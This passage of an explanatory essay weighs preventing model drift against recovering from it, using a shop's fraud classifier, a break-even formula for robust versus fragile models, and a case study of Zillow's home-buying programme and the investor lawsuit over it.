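With a floor of 85%, the agent that still corrects 80% of its errors is robust to this drift, but the agent in the last row is not, because the drift also made its mistakes harder to notice. An agent that relies on outdated knowledge may check its work against that same knowledge and find nothing wrong. It is therefore safer to base corrections on outside evidence, such as error messages and current documents, than on the agent's own opinion.

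The shop should record both levels. If it counts only completed tasks, corrections can hide a growing number of errors until the agent can no longer keep up. In the household study, recovery effort rose with the severity of the disturbance (a rank correlation of 0.82), so an increase could warn of trouble while most tasks still succeed. The shop can calculate recovery effort from the agent's logs without waiting for labels.

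Some steps cannot be undone. If an agent sends a refund to the wrong customer, it may be unable to get the money back even if it notices the mistake a second later. Such steps must be checked beforehand, for instance by asking a person to approve any refund above $500.

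## Choosing between prevention and recovery

The shop cannot afford every safeguard. Money spent on a more robust classifier can't also pay for faster labeling or a better fallback, and that classifier may be less accurate on ordinary days. Some writers prioritize prevention and others recovery, but both groups treat disruption as certain.

### The argument for prevention

Bennett and colleagues argue for prevention in healthcare. With one implicit step added, their reasoning is:

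1. Drift is inevitable.
2. Recovery is reactive, so it starts only after performance has fallen.
3. People suffer harm before the repair is complete.
4. Builders should therefore give priority to models that drift harms less.

The premise that drift is inevitable supports recovery and prevention equally well. Bennis (2025), in *Resilient-Native & Intelligent NextG Systems*, also assumes that disruptions are inevitable, and concludes that wireless networks must be able to recover from them. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) argues that recovery is the better measure of health in tightly connected systems such as infrastructure, where failures are bound to happen. A defender of prevention can reply that inevitable drift does not mean inevitable failure, since Model B goes through the same drift as Model A and never falls below the floor.

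A shop can do much of the work of recovery in advance, although recovery is often criticized as reactive. *Enactive Drift Regulation and the Emergence Machine* (2026) makes this criticism of retraining, and adds that retraining often erases knowledge that may become useful again. To prepare, a shop can rehearse its fallback, store old data and retrain on a schedule. Scheduled retraining did better than waiting for an alarm in Dasari's tests of abrupt and gradual drift. Wang and colleagues likewise point out that a network can adapt before, during and after a disruption. Such preparation answers the criticism well for gradual drift. After abrupt concept drift, however, the labels needed for retraining do not exist yet, so Model A keeps failing for at least the first week unless a fallback takes over.

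The third step is hard to deny, but prevention also harms customers, since Model B makes 200 more wrong decisions than Model A on every ordinary day. The conclusion therefore depends on the size of each harm, which Bennett and colleagues do not measure. They say their approach loses less efficiency than one built on redundancy, such as backup models, but they give no figures. Part of their support is an internal document from Symphony Health, their employer. They also accept that catastrophic shifts are hard to plan for, so every model needs some means of recovery.

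### The argument for recovery

Bennis's case for wireless networks applies to models as well:

1. Nobody can list every future shock.
2. Protection against the listed shocks uses up resources or accuracy.
3. A system that detects trouble and adapts does not need a list.
4. Designers should therefore give priority to recovery.

Engineers cannot prepare for every combination of failures. A network of 100 base stations has 4,950 possible pairs of failed stations and about 75 million possible sets of five. *Contested logistics* (2025), a study of strategic roads and railways, warns that preparing for familiar disruptions can even do harm, by making a system so specialised that it fails catastrophically in an unfamiliar one.

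But a model can keep working through a shock that nobody listed. A feature that has predicted fraud steadily through ten past changes may well keep doing so through the eleventh, whatever it is. Still, no fixed model can stay above the performance floor if the right answers change for enough purchases.

The accuracy lost to protection also varies too much for a general rule. On the bird photographs used by Sagawa and colleagues, robust training lowered average accuracy by less than one point. On school portraits, the steadiest models that Holzinger and Colletti tested were so much less accurate to begin with that they also did worse than other models on later data.

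The third step leaves out the assumptions behind a recovery plan. The shop can finish its repair in ten days only if chargebacks arrive within a week, the data feed works and engineers are available. An unforeseen shock can disrupt any of these. If a change in banking rules delayed chargebacks by another 30 days, the same repair would take 40 days. Adaptation can work without a list of possible shocks as long as the tools it relies on survive.

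### When the robust model makes fewer errors

Neither argument settles the choice without numbers. Let p be the everyday accuracy that the robust model gives up, s the drop of the fragile model and r the drop of the robust one, all in percentage points. Let T be the recovery time and D the interval between drifts, both in days. Over one interval, measured against the fragile model's usual accuracy, the losses in point-days are:

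- fragile model: s · T
- robust model: p · D + r · T

The robust model makes fewer errors if p · D + r · T < s · T, which means

D < (s − r) · T / p

For Models A and B, this gives 14 × 10 / 2 = 70 days. At that interval, both models make the same number of errors. Model B makes fewer errors if drifts come more often, and Model A makes fewer if they come less often.

| Change to the example | Break-even interval |
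|---|---|
| None | 70 days |
| Recovery takes 5 days | 35 days |
| Labels take 30 days, so recovery takes 33 | 231 days |
| Labels take 90 days, so recovery takes 93 | 651 days |
| Model B gives up 1 point on ordinary days, with the same drop | 140 days |
| Each extra error that a drop causes costs five times as much as an ordinary one | 350 days |

Faster recovery makes robustness less valuable, because a large drop does less damage when it is short. Slow labels make robustness more valuable, because they delay recovery. Solozobov gives label delays of 30 days or more for fraud, and with delays that long, Model B can be the better choice even if drift comes less than twice a year.

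Errors during a drop can cost more because they come all at once. The last row applies the higher cost only to the extra errors. If every error during the ten days costs five times as much, including those the models would have made anyway, the break-even is 310 days.

The formula also rules out some robust models altogether. If each repair finishes before the next drift, D is larger than T, so the robust model can be the better choice only if s − r is larger than p. This means it has to be more accurate than the fragile model after the drift, not just lose less accuracy.

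The formula still works when drift is irregular, provided the shop averages how often drifts come rather than the gaps between them. Suppose the shop thinks drifts are equally likely to come every 35 days or every 140 days. The average frequency is one drift every 56 days, so Model B has the lower expected number of errors. Averaging the intervals instead would give 87.5 days and wrongly favour Model A.

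### Where the calculation goes wrong

The formula assumes that the timing of drifts does not depend on the model or the date, but fraudsters choose when to attack. If they always attack during a ten-day sale, when purchases triple, the break-even rises from 70 to 190 days. They may also attack a model more often if it is easy to fool. If they cause a drift every 50 days against Model A and every 100 days against Model B, Model A loses an average of 3.6 points a day and Model B loses 2.4, including the 2 it loses on ordinary days.

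However, an adversary can find a weakness that did not show up in past drifts. Prorok and colleagues observe that well-designed networks can survive random faults but still be remarkably fragile under targeted attack. If fraudsters found a way to lower Model B's accuracy by 18 points too, the shop would be giving up 2 points of accuracy every day without any benefit.

Recurring drift usually favours recovery. If last December's pattern returns and the shop has kept the model that suited it, recovery might take two days, which lowers the break-even to 14 days. If retraining has erased the old pattern and the shop kept no copy, recovery takes the full ten days again. A Christmas pattern counts as two drifts a year, because the model has to adapt when the pattern starts and again when it ends.

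Small drops create a problem for the robust model, because the formula assumes that the shop repairs both models equally fast. Model B's fall to 86% triggers no alarm if the shop reacts only below 85%. A more sensitive detector could find a drop of that size within a day from the full stream of labels, but it would need 132 days with only 50 hand-checked purchases a day. If nobody notices the fall and it lasts until the next drift, Model B loses p + r = 6 points every day. The condition then becomes

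D < s · T / (p + r) = 180 / 6 = 30 days

A shop that chooses the robust model therefore still needs good monitoring. Without it, most of the advantage disappears.

### Harm that a repair cannot undo

The formula covers only the period before accuracy returns, but some harm continues afterward. *Resiliency and Robustness of Complex, Multi-Genre Networks* (2016) argues that robustness is a precondition for resilience in systems that are partly physical, because recovery is hard to build into a system where small failures grow into catastrophes. In a purely logical system such as a database, returning to an earlier state is easier, so robustness and resilience are more independent. A classifier is as easy to restore as a database, but restoring it does not bring back shipped goods or treat a patient whose illness it missed.

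Averages are also a poor guide when a single failure can end the business. Suppose each drift has a 2% chance of bankrupting the shop if it uses Model A. With a drift every 70 days, the shop has only a 35% chance of surviving ten years, and 200 fewer errors on ordinary days can't compensate for that. The shop should first limit what it can lose in one drift, for instance by capping the large orders it approves each day without review. It can then use the break-even to choose between the models.

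### Zillow's home purchases

In 2018 the American property website Zillow began to buy homes for cash, renovate them and resell them. Zillow (2021) said on an earnings call that the programme, Zillow Offers, depended on forecasting home prices three to six months ahead. The label delay was long because the company learned whether it had offered too much for a home only when it resold it.

It was also buying homes much faster than it was selling them. In the third quarter of 2021, it bought 9,680 and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). At that pace, a company that waits three to six months for a resale price buys roughly another 10,000 to 19,000 homes before it can judge the first purchase.

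Zillow's *Form 10-K* for 2021 and the third-quarter results that Zillow (2021) published show how the programme ended.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 October 2021 | Zillow announces that it will sign no new purchase contracts for the rest of the year |
| 2 November 2021 | It decides to close the programme, writes down its homes by about $304 million, and expects another $240 million to $265 million of losses, mainly on homes it has yet to buy |
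| 31 December 2021 | It still has contracts to buy homes for $108.7 million |
| 31 January 2022 | It has completed all of those purchases |

Zillow could stop making offers at once, but existing contracts kept it buying homes for up to 15 weeks. A better forecast in November could not have cancelled those contracts. The company could partly undo the purchases by reselling the homes, often at a loss. By early February 2022, it had sold or agreed terms for more than 85% of the homes it expected to resell. Zillow reported write-downs of $407.9 million for 2021 and lower inventory losses than expected in the fourth quarter. It still planned to cut about a quarter of its staff.

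Chief executive Rich Barton said on the call that Zillow could solve its forecasting problems in most markets. But Fortune (2021) quotes him as saying that the programme would be consistently profitable only at a large scale, which would put too much equity capital at risk given how unpredictable prices had become. A shorter recovery time would not have removed that risk.

The cause of the losses is in dispute. In its annual report, the company blames unpredictable home prices and limited capacity, made worse by the pandemic and by shortages of labour and supplies. On the call, its finance chief said that the forecasts had at first lagged behind rising prices, and that price growth then slowed sharply. This would be concept drift, because the same house no longer implied the same future price.

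Investors who sued Zillow put much of the blame on its managers. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, sets out their allegations. They allege that Zillow missed its buying targets and responded with "Project Ketchup", which raised offers above the prices its algorithm and analysts recommended. According to the complaint, these increases, or "overlays", averaged between 4% and 8% from about June to August 2021. Zillow also allegedly cut what it paid for renovations, so contractors refused jobs and unsold homes piled up.

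On the call, Zillow forecast a loss of 5% to 7% per home for the fourth quarter, which is close to the size of the alleged overlays. That match doesn't prove the investors right, because Zillow would have bought fewer and different homes if it had made lower offers.

No court has decided how much of Zillow's loss came from its forecasts. In 2022 the court had to treat the investors' allegations as true, and it let most of the suit proceed. Later rulings, which Zillow (2026) attached to a petition to the US Supreme Court, allowed the investors to sue as a group. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* gives September 2027 as the trial date. The suit is about whether Zillow misled investors, so even a verdict may not show how much the forecasts contributed to the loss.

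A more robust model might have reduced the losses if the forecasts failed, but it would have helped little if managers overrode the model. Under either explanation, limiting the number of homes the company bought before the first resale prices came in would have reduced the losses.

### Dividing a budget among three goals

Communications engineers describe the choice as a trade-off among robustness, resilience and efficiency. *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems* considers this trade-off crucial for the design of future networks. Robustness requires spare equipment, which reduces efficiency, while resilience deals with events that exceed the spare capacity. Bennis calls the trade-off "unexplored" and poses it as a question, but gives no equation or measurements.

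The break-even formula covers a small part of the choice between prevention and recovery. The accuracy given up on ordinary days, p, represents lost efficiency, the drop in accuracy during a drift measures robustness, and the recovery time measures resilience. The table gives the losses in point-days over 70 days and adds a hypothetical compromise model that is 91.5% accurate on ordinary days and loses 10 points in a drift.

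| Option | Lost to lower everyday accuracy | Lost in the drop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, 10-day recovery | 0 | 180 | 180 |
| Model B, 10-day recovery | 140 | 40 | 180 |
| Compromise, 10-day recovery | 35 | 100 | 135 |
| Model A, 5-day recovery | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Model B, 5-day recovery | 140 | 20 | 160 |

The compromise beats both original models, although it falls to 81.5% and so fails for ten days. Such a model may not exist for a given task, but the shop should look for one before committing to either extreme. Halving the recovery time saves 90 point-days with Model A but only 20 with Model B, so the shop should check what a very fast repair adds before paying for it on top of a very robust model. The table leaves out the price of the faster repair. If that price is more than the shop would lose from 9,000 wrong decisions per drift, the faster repair isn't worthwhile even for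 Model A.

### How prevention and recovery affect each other

Researchers often study prevention and recovery separately. Holzinger and Colletti, for example, call their measurements of built-in robustness "orthogonal" to research on when and how to retrain. Much of the argument that the two affect each other therefore relies on arithmetic and on evidence from other fields.

A robust model leaves more time for recovery. With a drift every 70 days, Model B stays above the floor until the next drift, so the shop could wait 67 days for labels and spend three days on the repair without a failure. On the same schedule, Model A would be below the floor for all 70 days. A slower repair can also be safer. A staged release like the one Sadeghian and colleagues tested would raise the break-even for Models A and B to roughly 100 days, so a shop that wants careful releases has more reason to choose a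 robust model.

The same protection can hide decay. Suppose that drift lowers the three independent classifiers that vote on each purchase from 92% to 74% one after another:

| Classifiers that have fallen to 74% | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| One | 96% |
| Two | 90% |
| All three | 83% |

Two of the three classifiers can fail while the vote stays well above the floor, so the third failure looks sudden. The shop can avoid this surprise by measuring each classifier separately. People can also hide a system's weaknesses. Woods argues that staff often compensate for a brittle system by anticipating trouble, so managers do not see the need for spare capacity and may cut it. The argument draws on case studies from settings such as emergency departments, not on tests of machine learning systems.

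A system that rarely fails may also get too little practice at recovering. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that software agents that coped with constant noise but not with a disturbed start had often encountered few such starts in training. Engineers who never have to repair a model could similarly lose the skill, although an experiment on software agents cannot establish that. Woods reports that some operators of digital infrastructure accept small failures even during important periods, because their staff learn from these failures how to handle larger ones.

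Confidence in recovery can also lead the shop to weaken prevention. This is sensible when the confidence is justified, since halving the recovery time halves the break-even interval. But the shop may underestimate its recovery time if it relies on easy rehearsals. Suppose drifts come every 50 days and recovery takes five days in rehearsals. The break-even interval is then 35 days, so the shop chooses Model A and expects 3,000 fewer errors per drift than with Model B. If a real recovery takes 20 days because labels are late, Model A instead makes 18,000 more errors than Model B. Choosing Model A is right only if the chance of such a delay is below 3,000 / (3,000 + 18,000), or about 14%.
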